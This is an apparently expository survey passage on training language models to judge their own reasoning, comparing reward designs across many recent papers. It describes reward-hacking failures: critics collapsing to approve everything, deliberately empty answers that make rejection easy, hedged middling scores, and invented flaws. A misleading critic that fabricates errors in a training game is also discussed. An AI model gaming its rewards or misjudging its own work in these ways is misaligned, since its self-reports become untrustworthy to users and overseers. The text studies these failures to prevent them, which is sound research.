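In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, the model critiques each step of its solution and scores it 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Blank lines separate the steps. The researchers, from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 wrote critiques of that model's solutions, and the researchers filtered the results to 5,056 examples, requiring among other things that GPT-5's score for the final answer agree with the answer key. They used these examples to teach the model the format, then trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO.

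Write a for the final answer in a sample, a* for the answer in the key, and s for the score the model gives its final answer. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two main rewards are

$$R_{\text{reason}} = z = \mathbb{1}[a = a^*], \qquad R_{\text{crit}} = \mathbb{1}[s = z]$$

where 𝟙[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A third reward, R_format, is the share of steps that have a properly formed critique. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage as before, but different tokens in one sample can now get different advantages. For token t in sample k,

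$$A_{k,t} = \lambda_{\text{reason}}A^{(k)}_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{format}}A^{(k)}_{\text{format}} + \lambda_{\text{crit}}\,\alpha\,A^{(k)}_{\text{crit}}\,\mathbb{1}[t \text{ is in a critique}]$$

The last factor is the mask, which is 0 for reasoning tokens, so the reward for a good verdict doesn't apply to them. The reward for a right answer also applies to critiques, because a critique can influence the next step. The λs are weights. α compensates for critiques being only part of the text, and equals the total number of tokens divided by the number of critique tokens. On AIME24 the model wrote about 6,000 reasoning tokens and 2,600 critique tokens per problem, which would make α about 3.3.

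Suppose the model answers one question four times, with perfect formatting each time:

| Sample | Answer | Final score s | R_reason | R_crit | A_reason | A_crit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Both rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every advantage is +1 or −1. Without the mask, and with equal weights and no α, the reasoning in sample 4 would get −1 + 1 = 0, so training would not discourage the wrong solution. A model could even get critique reward by writing obviously bad answers and rejecting them. With the mask, the reasoning gets −1 and only the critiques get credit for the verdict.

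The researchers first train without the critique reward, then alternate between the two main rewards every 40 training steps to keep the objectives from conflicting. During an answer phase, everything in sample 2, including the false verdict, gets +1. During a critique phase, the false verdict gets about −3.3 and the reasoning tokens get nothing.

The mask separates critiques from reasoning, but every critique in a solution shares the reward for the last verdict. On AIME24, a solution contains around 250 short steps. If the model approves a false step early on and then correctly rejects its final answer, training reinforces the false approval too. In one failure shown in the paper, the critic approves the statement that 3 megaparsecs equal 3,000 parsecs (the correct number is 3 million).

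The next table shows averages across five mathematics benchmarks. The third row is for a model trained without the critique reward, and its accuracy was calculated by adding up the correct answers in the verdict counts in the paper's appendix. The same calculation for the fully trained model matches its published accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) |
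|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | – | – |
| After imitation | 39.1 | 98.8 | 11.4 |
| After RL without critique reward | about 48.8 | 95.7 | 21.2 |
| After RL with critique reward | 48.4 | 89.8 | 42.6 |
| The same model, critiques switched off | 48.5 | – | – |

The critique reward clearly improved the critic. It doubled the share of wrong answers the critic caught, though the critic's accuracy on right answers fell by about six points. The reward did not help the model solve more problems.

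Writing the critiques also doesn't seem to help while the model is solving. They add over 40% to the length of the text, but accuracy stays the same when they are switched off by changing only the system prompt. The paper's explanation is that the model acquired its reasoning ability in training and no longer needs the critiques to use it. That may be right, but the base model already checks itself in its ordinary reasoning, and this checking continues when the tagged critiques are switched off. In the paper's showcase example, a lottery problem, the model proposes an invalid shortcut and writes "Wait, no" in the reasoning step itself. The critique then rejects a formula that the reasoning had already begun to abandon. Testing whether the critiques contributed to accuracy even in training would require an equally long training run on the base model without them.

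Even the improved critic misses more than half of the wrong answers, and the reliability of its approvals depends heavily on the problem set. About 9% of the answers it approved on MATH500 were wrong, compared with 66% on Minerva, a harder set with many science questions.

For individual steps, the paper's main result is an F1 of 67.4%, the harmonic mean of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. A critic that approves everything would therefore score 0. The best of the seven process reward models used for comparison, which are separate models that score reasoning steps, reached 65.9%, even with its cut-off between right and wrong tuned on the test labels. But those models were trained on longer steps, and the paper warns against treating this as a direct comparison.

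The step labels also came from another model, GPT-5-mini, not people. The researchers checked them on AIME24 against Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model from Anthropic. The two agreed on 88% of steps, but GPT-5-mini labeled 19% of the steps wrong and Claude only 10%. The critic's F1 was nearly the same with Claude's labels (71.4%) as with GPT-5-mini's (71.0%), which is reassuring, particularly because GPT-5 had written the critiques that the model first imitated. Still, these results come from one small model and one training run.

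The researchers also tried using the critic's step scores as an extra reward for the reasoning. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries fell by 0.5 points. They did not consider this a robust gain.

### Does a verdict need its own reward?

If rewarding verdicts improves the critic without changing accuracy, a reward for the final answer might be enough. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two options. Its model alternates between "solve" and "verify", as in SPOC, and stops when it judges a solution correct. In the process-level version, each solution and each verdict earns its own reward, +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. In the outcome-level version, the whole response shares one reward of +1 or −1, based on the last solution.

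The process-level version needs a fair baseline for each message. Judging a wrong solution is usually harder than judging a right one, so comparing all verifications with each other would add noise. Ma and colleagues therefore group messages by the rewards that came before them. For example, a third message that follows a failed attempt and a correct rejection is compared only with other messages with the same reward history (−1, +1).

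The scores are average accuracies over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Untrained | After imitation | Reward for every message | Reward for the last solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

Rewarding only the last solution works about as well as rewarding every message, or better. Most of the large jump from imitation in the bottom row probably comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, learning to use abilities it already had. The version its developers tuned to follow instructions averages 59.9 with no training from Ma's team, and imitating an equal number of long chains of thought from another reasoning model gives 58.4. The reinforcement learning added about three points.

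In SPOC's MATH500 results, the 8B model scored 61.0% with Corr, 59.8% with Last and 58.4% with All. Corr's lead over Last, which gives the critic no reward, was only 6 problems. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Corr beat Last but lost to All, and on AIME24 it lost to Last and tied with All. The equilibrium argument is sound within its scope, but these results only weakly support its practical importance.

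The critic in *Stepwise Think-Critique* probably needed its own reward because it gives its last verdict after the model has answered, when a wrong verdict can't affect the answer reward. After training on answers alone, the critic caught 21% of errors. In S2R, approving a wrong solution ends the response and loses the reward, so the answer reward also gives the critic some training. Ma's team found that outcome-level training improved its ability to catch wrong solutions, but that the process-level reward improved overall verdict accuracy more. This makes sense because the process-level reward counts every verdict equally, whether or not it affects the result.

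None of these rewards touches the method by which the critic reaches its verdict. That comes largely from the imitation data, and here Ma's team made an interesting comparison. When they asked existing models to verify a solution, the models tended to solve the problem again and compare answers, even under instructions not to. The researchers call this problem-solving verification. They also collected "confirmative" verifications, which check the answer by some other route, such as working backwards from it. They trained models on each kind and looked at the verdicts on first solutions to MATH500 problems:

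| Base model | Style | Right solutions accepted (%) | Wrong solutions caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Problem-solving | 87.3 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confirmative | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | Problem-solving | 90.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | Confirmative | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Problem-solving | 91.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Confirmative | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Solving the problem again gave more accurate verdicts overall, by about 15 points for each model. Ma's team nevertheless chose the confirmative style because it caught more errors. They suspect that a model solving a problem again is too influenced by its first solution. The choice also suits a system that stops at the first approval, because the model can try again after the critic rejects a right solution but not after it approves a wrong one.

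### Judging correctly and giving useful advice

A correct verdict may not help the actor much. If the critic says only "Step 2 is wrong", the actor still has to work out what to do instead. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a critic's discriminability, its ability to judge whether a response is right, from its helpfulness, its ability to give advice that leads to a better one. The actor stays fixed while the critic is trained, which makes it easier to see how each reward affects the critic.

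The obvious reward for a critic is whether the actor gets the problem right after reading the critique. Let r(y) be 1 if response y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let y′ be the refinement. Xi's team tried three versions:

$$r_{\text{refine}} = r(y'), \qquad r_{\Delta} = r(y') - r(y)$$

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong and } y' \text{ is right} \\ 0.2 & \text{if both are right} \\ 0 & \text{if } y' \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

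The first two rewards rank critiques of the same response identically, because the critic can't change the original response and subtracting r(y) lowers every critique's reward by the same amount. In experiments on GSM8K, both produced an overly conservative critic that learned to protect right answers but fixed few wrong ones. The third reward produced an aggressive critic that fixed more wrong answers but also put more right ones at risk.

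An invented example shows how a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones would end up at these extremes. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a vague request to try again turns 30% of right answers wrong and 30% of wrong answers right. Always asking for a retry fixes 9 wrong answers and spoils 21 right ones. Under r_refine, never asking earns 70 and always asking earns 58, so the critic learns never to ask. Under r_correction, never asking earns 70 × 0.2 = 14 and always asking earns 49 × 0.2 + 9 = 18.8, so it learns always to ask. The team's training curves show the same weakness. Under each of the three rewards, the critic became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the others.

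Their remedy is to train in two stages. In the first, the critic earns r_dis, which is 1 if its verdict on the original response is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

with a penalty for drifting away from the critic that the first stage produced. The weight β₁ keeps the critic from giving up accurate verdicts in exchange for persuasive advice. On MATH, with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as actor and critic, the results in percent were:

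| Critic | Accuracy after refinement | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| Reward based on refinement only (GRPO) | 53.9 | 71.4 |
| Two stages | 58.4 | 85.2 |

In a smaller 3-billion-parameter version, leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.6%, and leaving out the second lowered it to 45.9%. The first stage, which is devoted to verdicts, matters less for final accuracy than the paper's emphasis on it suggests, partly because the second stage also rewards verdicts. Without the verdict reward and the penalty in the second stage, accuracy was 47.3%.

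Xi and colleagues also address the objection that extra computation might explain the gain. When they trained the 7B actor directly with reinforcement learning and no critic, it reached 49.8%, or 56.8% with a majority vote among twelve of its answers. One response, one critique and one refinement reached 58.4%. This is one of the stronger results in favour of critiques, because the majority vote used much more computation at test time.

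The gains are smaller when the actor is already a reasoning model. With a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the critic raised accuracy on MATH500 from 84.6% to 86.6%. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems outside the training data, it raised accuracy from 21.6% to 30.4%. But the critic trained by imitation raised it to 29.8%, even though only 24.4% of that critic's verdicts were right, hardly more than if it had approved every answer. Much of the improvement on TheoremQA may therefore come from giving the actor a second attempt.

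### Learned and imitated reflection in agents

The rewards described so far depend on an answer key, but there is usually no key for the individual actions of an agent, a model that acts over many steps in an environment. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of experts instead. At each point in a recording, the method samples an action from the untrained model and keeps it if it differs from the expert's. The model in training then sees both actions in random order, reasons in its own words about which is better, and picks one. It earns 1 for the expert's action and 0.1 for another action that the environment allows, and it loses 0.5 if it leaves out the required tags. The model is given no example explanations to imitate, and its reasoning is not scored.

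This assumes that the expert's action is better than the alternative. When the two are equally good, the reward still counts the alternative as a mistake. The researchers consider this rare in their environments, where the untrained model does far worse than the experts.

The choice between two actions is only a warm-up. Afterwards the model learns to imitate the expert's actions in the ordinary way, and at test time it acts without seeing any candidates. The comparison of most interest here is with a method called Early Experience, which runs both actions, sees what happens, writes a reflection explaining why the expert's was better, and trains the model to reproduce that text. The scores average three benchmarks, covering simulated household tasks, web shopping and science experiments:

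| Training | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert actions | 45.2 | 27.9 |
| Imitating actions and written reflections | 46.7 | 21.6 |
| Learning to choose, then imitating actions | 51.5 | 33.2 |

Learning to judge helped both models, while imitating reflection helped one slightly and harmed the other. The warm-up adds training, but Qwen3-8B reached only 46.1 with twice as much ordinary imitation training.

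Imitating reflections can still help. *Critic-CoT* had already reported gains from critiques that a model wrote about its own solutions, and *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) reports that agents improve when they train on their own explanations of past attempts. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) likewise has an agent review a finished attempt, judge how far it had got at each step, and learn to predict those judgements. In both agent papers, the agent learns from text it wrote itself, which may matter as much as the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

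Liu's team also tested how much of the benefit comes from written reasoning. They added a final stage of reinforcement learning on the tasks and varied only the warm-up for Qwen3-8B. The average score was 54.8 with no warm-up and 57.9 with the full one. It was 53.7 when the model had to choose an action without reasoning first, so under this reward the warm-up helped only if the model wrote out its reasoning. But direct preference optimisation, which makes the expert's action more probable than the alternative without using written reasoning, reached 56.2 on the same pairs. A fair part of the benefit seems to come from training on good actions paired with bad ones.

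In a last experiment, the researchers interfered with the model's reasoning. On 400 new pairs of household actions, the model picked the expert's action 86.5% of the time after the warm-up, compared with 45.0% before. When the researchers closed the reasoning block before the trained model could write anything, it still picked correctly 80.8% of the time. When they inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action as if the model had written it, accuracy fell to 50.8% for the trained model and 2.3% for the untrained one. The written reasoning therefore affects the choice, but the trained model could use most of what it had learned about judging actions without writing any.

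## Using one network as both solver and judge

An agent that first learned to choose between actions later acted better on tasks where it had no options to compare. Sharing one network between actor and critic makes this transfer possible, because every update to the critic also changes the weights that the actor uses. Sharing also creates a risk that an update will make the critic more lenient, or make its job easier, and so raise the reward without improving the answers.

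### What training to judge does for solving

Chen and colleagues measured the transfer in both directions. They took Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another to judge its own solutions. The second copy answered each training question several times, and a rule-based checker labelled the answers right or wrong. The model then read one of its solutions and was rewarded only for a verdict that matched the label, not for solving the problem. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that approved everything would be right only half the time.

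Each solving score below is an average across six mathematics benchmarks. The verdicts in the last column are on solutions written by a different model, a 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Size | Trained to | Problems solved (%) | Tokens per problem | Verdicts that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | (untrained) | – | – | 45.6 |
| 1.5B | Solve | 20.2 | 1,604 | 46.0 |
| 1.5B | Judge | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.3 |
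| 3B | (untrained) | – | – | 59.8 |
| 3B | Solve | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.2 |
| 3B | Judge | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.7 |
| 7B | (untrained) | – | – | 64.5 |
| 7B | Solve | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.8 |
| 7B | Judge | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.5 |

On average, the models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve, and the 7B judge-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens. Results varied widely by benchmark, however. At 7B, the judge-trained model scored higher on MATH500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but much lower on the 2025 AIME (11.7% against 18.1%).

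Matching the model trained to solve may also be a low bar. The main comparison leaves out the untrained models' solving scores, but a smaller experiment includes one for the 1.5B model. With a majority vote among 32 answers, that model scored 52.2% on MATH500 before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists the untrained 7B model at 73.8% on MATH500, higher than Chen's solving-trained model and only slightly lower than the judging-trained one. The two papers sampled answers differently, so this comparison is rough, but neither kind of training seems to have added much on that benchmark.

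Chen and colleagues think the judging-trained models write less because they check their work only when something looks wrong. Another possibility is that these models stayed close to their original response length. Training to solve tends to lengthen responses, as it did for R1-Zero, while training to judge doesn't reward longer solutions. To test their explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The judging-trained model recovered much more often than the untrained one, and the solving-trained model only slightly more often. Judging practice therefore does seem to help a model correct errors as it goes, though this may not be why its responses are shorter.

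The paper's main claim is that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve judging. The second part of this claim holds for the two smaller models in the table. Training to solve raised verdict accuracy by only 0.4 points at 1.5B and lowered it by 4.6 at 3B. At 7B, however, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 from training to judge. In these results, the asymmetry is limited to the smaller models, and it may well disappear as models grow.

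It may last longer when models judge their own solutions. Pan's table includes a 7B model trained only to solve. On average across five benchmarks, it solved 41.7% of problems and correctly judged 46.6% of its own solutions. Approving every solution would have scored 41.7%, so learning to solve had left the model hardly better at judging its own work than if it had approved everything. Pan's 7B model and Chen's started from different versions of Qwen2.5 and were trained differently, so the comparison is suggestive at most, but it fits a pattern in which a model learns to judge other work while staying lenient towards its own.

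Chen's team got the best results by alternating between training the model to solve problems and training it to judge solutions. This raised the 7B model's average from 38.9% to 40.3% and the 1.5B model's from 20.2% to 22.7%. Mixing both rewards into every training step lowered the 7B average to 37.2%.

### When the critic's own verdict is the reward

Chen's experiments use an answer key to check whether a verdict is right. Many tasks have no key, but the critic's verdict could itself serve as the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for instruction following. A prompt might limit the reply to three bullet points, require it to name Paris and forbid the word "travel". The researchers turn each prompt into a checklist, and a critic answers Yes or No for each item. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of items marked Yes, so two Yes answers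 out of three give a reward of 2/3.

Suppose the network in training is also the critic. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the actor gives response y to prompt x, and s_θ(x, y) for the critic's score. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s_\theta(x, y)$$

and a small change in the weights θ changes it by approximately

$$\Delta J \approx \sum_y \Delta\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s_\theta(x, y) \;+\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \Delta s_\theta(x, y)$$

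The first sum grows when the actor writes more of the responses that the critic already rates highly. The second grows when the critic raises its scores for responses the actor already writes. With a separate, frozen critic, the second sum is zero. With shared weights, both sums can raise the measured reward, and that reward does not favour better responses over a more lenient critic. Dash and colleagues call this gradient coupling. As a second cause, they point to the critic's likely overconfidence about the responses that an actor with the same weights produces most easily.

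The researchers then ran the experiment without any safeguards. Accuracy on IFEval, a test whose instructions a simple program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. They call this failure always-yes collapse, because the critic starts answering Yes for almost every response and item. Every response in a group then earns the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no training signal.

In a comparison run, a frozen copy of the initial model served as critic. Accuracy was 73.8% after 200 steps, so the model neither improved nor collapsed. Training with a weak critic doesn't improve the model, but collapse seems to require a critic that can change along with the actor.

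Dash and colleagues tested several remedies together. The critic votes more than once on each item, which reduces noise. It also trains on examples with known labels, and on the model's current responses where the critic's votes lean clearly one way (at least 75% Yes, or at most 37.5%). A penalty lowers the rate of Yes votes on items where the votes were split or leaned Yes but the response as a whole failed.

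| Version, after 100 steps | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8 |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.6 |
| Also training on current responses | 76.3 |
| The same with eight votes | 77.0 |

These runs stopped at 100 steps, so they don't show whether the remedies would still work at step 400. Even the successful version did not rely on its own judgement alone, because the labelled examples brought in outside information. The same starting model did far better with separate critics. After 200 steps, it reached 82.4% with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as the critic and 84.0% with the open GPT-OSS-120B. Those critics are larger and more capable, so their independence explains only part of the gap.

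### Correct verdicts on empty answers

Checking the critic's verdicts against an outside standard removes the reward for false approval, but it leaves another way to cheat. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write programs and to judge pairs of its own programs. Test cases determine whether each program works, and the critic earns reward when its scores agree with the tests, so it gains nothing by approving broken programs.

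Training one network as both actor and critic can fail if the actor writes empty or obviously broken programs, because the critic can give them scores near zero and be right every time. Suppose genuine attempts succeed 10% of the time and the critic judges 60% of them correctly. If the two rewards count equally, the model earns an average of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 from genuine attempts, but 0 + 1 = 1 from empty programs.

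An answer check prevents always-yes collapse because "this is correct" is false when the answer is wrong, but it can't prevent the empty-answer failure, where "this is wrong" is true. Since that verdict is accurate, training has to restrict which answers can earn the critic a reward. Singh and colleagues train the critic only on pairs that contain at least one working program, so the critic gets no reward when the actor writes only empty programs. *Stepwise Think-Critique* addresses the same incentive with a mask that keeps the critique reward from being applied to the reasoning tokens. The main text of *V1* describes the empty-answer loop but doesn't measure it, so it's unclear how readily the loop occurs.

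The critic can also collapse by refusing to commit itself. Let y be 1 if a program works and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the critic's score on a scale from 0 to 1. A natural reward is 1 − |v − y|. If the program works with probability p, a score of v earns on average

$$p\,v + (1-p)(1-v)$$

When p is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for every v. A critic that can't distinguish good programs from bad ones loses nothing by giving each a middling score, and it never risks a reward of zero. Singh and colleagues therefore reward the critic only when its score is within 0.2 of the truth, so a score of 0.5 never receives a reward.

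Judging in pairs also limits the effect of leniency, because leniency affects both programs in a pair and much of it cancels out. On one problem, a critic that scored programs one at a time gave 12 of 16 candidates full marks, although only four were right, and it selected a wrong one. Comparing them in pairs led to a correct choice. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, pairwise judging raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's selected answers from 66.1% to 73.3%. However, a ranking alone can't show that every candidate is wrong.

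Joint training also raised the actor's single-attempt accuracy by 2.7 to 8.7 points over ordinary reinforcement learning on three coding benchmarks. It did so even though the model wrote half as many solutions per problem during training and used the rest of its budget for judging.

### Solution and verdict in one pass

Of the systems in this section, FABSVer comes closest to self-talk. The model writes its reasoning, its answer and a verification of that answer in one continuous output. SPOC rewarded its solutions and verdicts separately, but Pan and colleagues give the whole output a single reward, based on the answer key:

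| Answer | Verdict "Correct" | Verdict "Incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

With this table, a model gains nothing by leaving its answer empty. Suppose an honest attempt is right with probability p. If the model then writes "Incorrect", its average reward is 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.25p. A deliberately wrong answer with the same verdict gets only 0.25, so trying is always at least as good. The table also favors the verdict "Correct", which gets an average reward of p. That is more than 0.25 + 0.25p whenever p is above one third, so a model that thinks its answer has a 40% chance of being right should call it correct, although it is more likely to be wrong.

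Early in training, the critic called nearly every answer correct, and its reward rose only because the actor was improving. Pan and colleagues call this free-riding. Once the actor's progress slowed, approving everything no longer increased the reward, and the model began to identify its own errors.

How much the model appears to have learned about judging depends on the baseline. The 1.5B model judged 91.7% of its AIME answers correctly, but it solved only 4.6% of the problems, so rejecting every answer would have scored about 95%. The next table gives the same comparison for the 7B model. The third column is the score for giving every answer the same verdict, using whichever verdict scores higher on that benchmark.

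| Benchmark | Problems solved (%) | Best constant verdict (%) | Model's verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 88.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0 | 59.0 | 70.1 |
| AIME24 | 13.8 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| AMC23 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 76.9 |
| Minerva | 35.4 | 64.6 | 47.5 |

The critic shows skill on three of the five benchmarks. On AIME24 it does no better than rejecting every answer would, and on Minerva it does much worse than that. The critic in *Stepwise Think-Critique* also had trouble on Minerva.

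Training the model to write the verdict in the same pass took 51% to 71% as much computing time as RISE, an earlier method that generates verdicts separately. The 7B model also solved 44.1% of problems on average, compared with 41.7% for the model trained only to solve. But Pan's team periodically reset the reference copy that keeps a model from drifting too far. Without those resets the average was 42.6%, so learning to judge probably accounts for less than half of the improvement.

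### Judging the critic's reasons

Rewarding a critic for its verdict can leave its reasons unchecked. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when training a critic to grade mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the critic learned to predict those scores. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the critic's. A critic could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it described.

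The paper's remedy, meta-verification, uses a second critic to check whether the flaws reported by the first one exist and whether they justify its score. This meta-verifier was trained on analyses rated by experts. The first critic's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so invented flaws lowered the reward even when the score was right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so they partly measure how well the first critic had learned to get high ratings from it.

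Shao and colleagues argue that the second critic, the meta-verifier, is more reliable than the first because checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. This is their response to the objection that the second critic needs a third to check it. They relied on this difference in reliability to label new proofs automatically. The first critic analysed each proof many times, the meta-verifier checked any objections, and a proof got a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labels.

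Judging its own proofs was harder for the model. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore added self-assessment to the actor's reward. Let s now be the separate critic's score for the proof, s′ the actor's own score, and m the meta-verifier's rating of the actor's self-assessment. For a properly formatted output, the reward is

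$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

An actor that writes a worthless proof and gives itself full marks scores 0. If it admits the failure and identifies the real flaws, it scores 0.24, but if it invents the flaws, it may score 0. A complete proof with an accurate assessment scores 1, so the actor can gain by admitting failure but gains more by succeeding.

The way the actor and critic share weights also helps keep the critic from approving every answer. Each round trained the critic first, then started the actor from the critic's weights and trained it on the critic's scores. The actor inherits the critic's skill, but training the actor doesn't make the critic that grades it more lenient.

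At test time, the final model both wrote proofs and judged them. For each hard problem it started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. After this training, one network can evidently judge its own work well, at least with a great deal of computation. Shao and colleagues describe the resulting critic as "faithful", meaning that the flaws it reports exist. Meta-verification doesn't test whether those flaws led to the score it gave.

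### Helpful and misleading critics

An actor also has to decide when to believe a critique. If all the critiques it sees in training are sound, it can succeed by always following them. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) uses the Critic-Discernment Game to prevent this.

The actor first solves a problem. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without giving the solution. If the answer is right, a misleading critic makes up an error and tries to persuade the actor to change it. The actor isn't told which critic it faces. It wins by keeping a right answer or correcting a wrong one. The helpful critic wins when the actor corrects itself, and the misleading critic wins when the actor abandons a right answer. All three roles start from the same model but are trained separately, so they become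 different networks.

After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was better at judging whether a solution step was correct. Its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 67.5% on MATH500 and from 64.4% to 69.3% on GSM8K, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong steps. Its accuracy at solving MATH500 problems rose less, from 49.4% to 51.7%, compared with 50.8% after ordinary training on the model's own correct answers.

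The researchers also removed one critic at a time and measured how much accuracy changed when the model reviewed its answers:

| Training | GSM8K (points) | MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No game | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Both critics | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Misleading critic only | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Helpful critic only | −1.2 | −0.5 |

Only the full game made self-correction useful on both benchmarks. With only one kind of critic, the actor can win by always ignoring criticism or always accepting it, and both single-critic versions did worse on MATH500 than the model trained without the game. The differences are small, some only a few problems, but they are consistent with the reasoning behind the game. Chen's balanced batches similarly remove the advantage of responding to every input in the same way.

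### The model's own errors and other people's

A model's leniency towards its own work could come from shared weights, which give the judge the same gaps in knowledge as the solver, or from the position of the text in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the two explanations by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own response. In the second case, the error appears as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. If a model fixes the error only when it is in the user's message, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

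Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's text}}$$

A blind spot of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own text. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could already correct these errors and needed only a prompt to do so.

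Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Ordinary instruction datasets contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct an error, while texts from reasoning models contain many. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 such texts reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the texts weren't about mathematics and the tests mostly covered it. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none. On two of the three test sets, a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with errors in its own text than with errors in other text.

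Tsui also found a direction in the internal activations of two models that tracks whether an error is in the user's text or the model's. Shifting the activations towards the "user" side made the models correct more of the errors in their own text. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

These results show that position matters, but the 64.5% comes from planted errors, many of them trivial. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest. Moving the text to another place in the conversation can't solve this circularity problem.

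*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. The inflation was largest when the model rating the text had also written it.

If position and attribution cause some of the leniency, a model might review its work better in a fresh session, where it doesn't see the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. The F1 scores below combine the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

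| Review | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Same session, first review | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7 |
| New session, with the original request | 23.8 |
| New session, with only the finished text | 28.6 |

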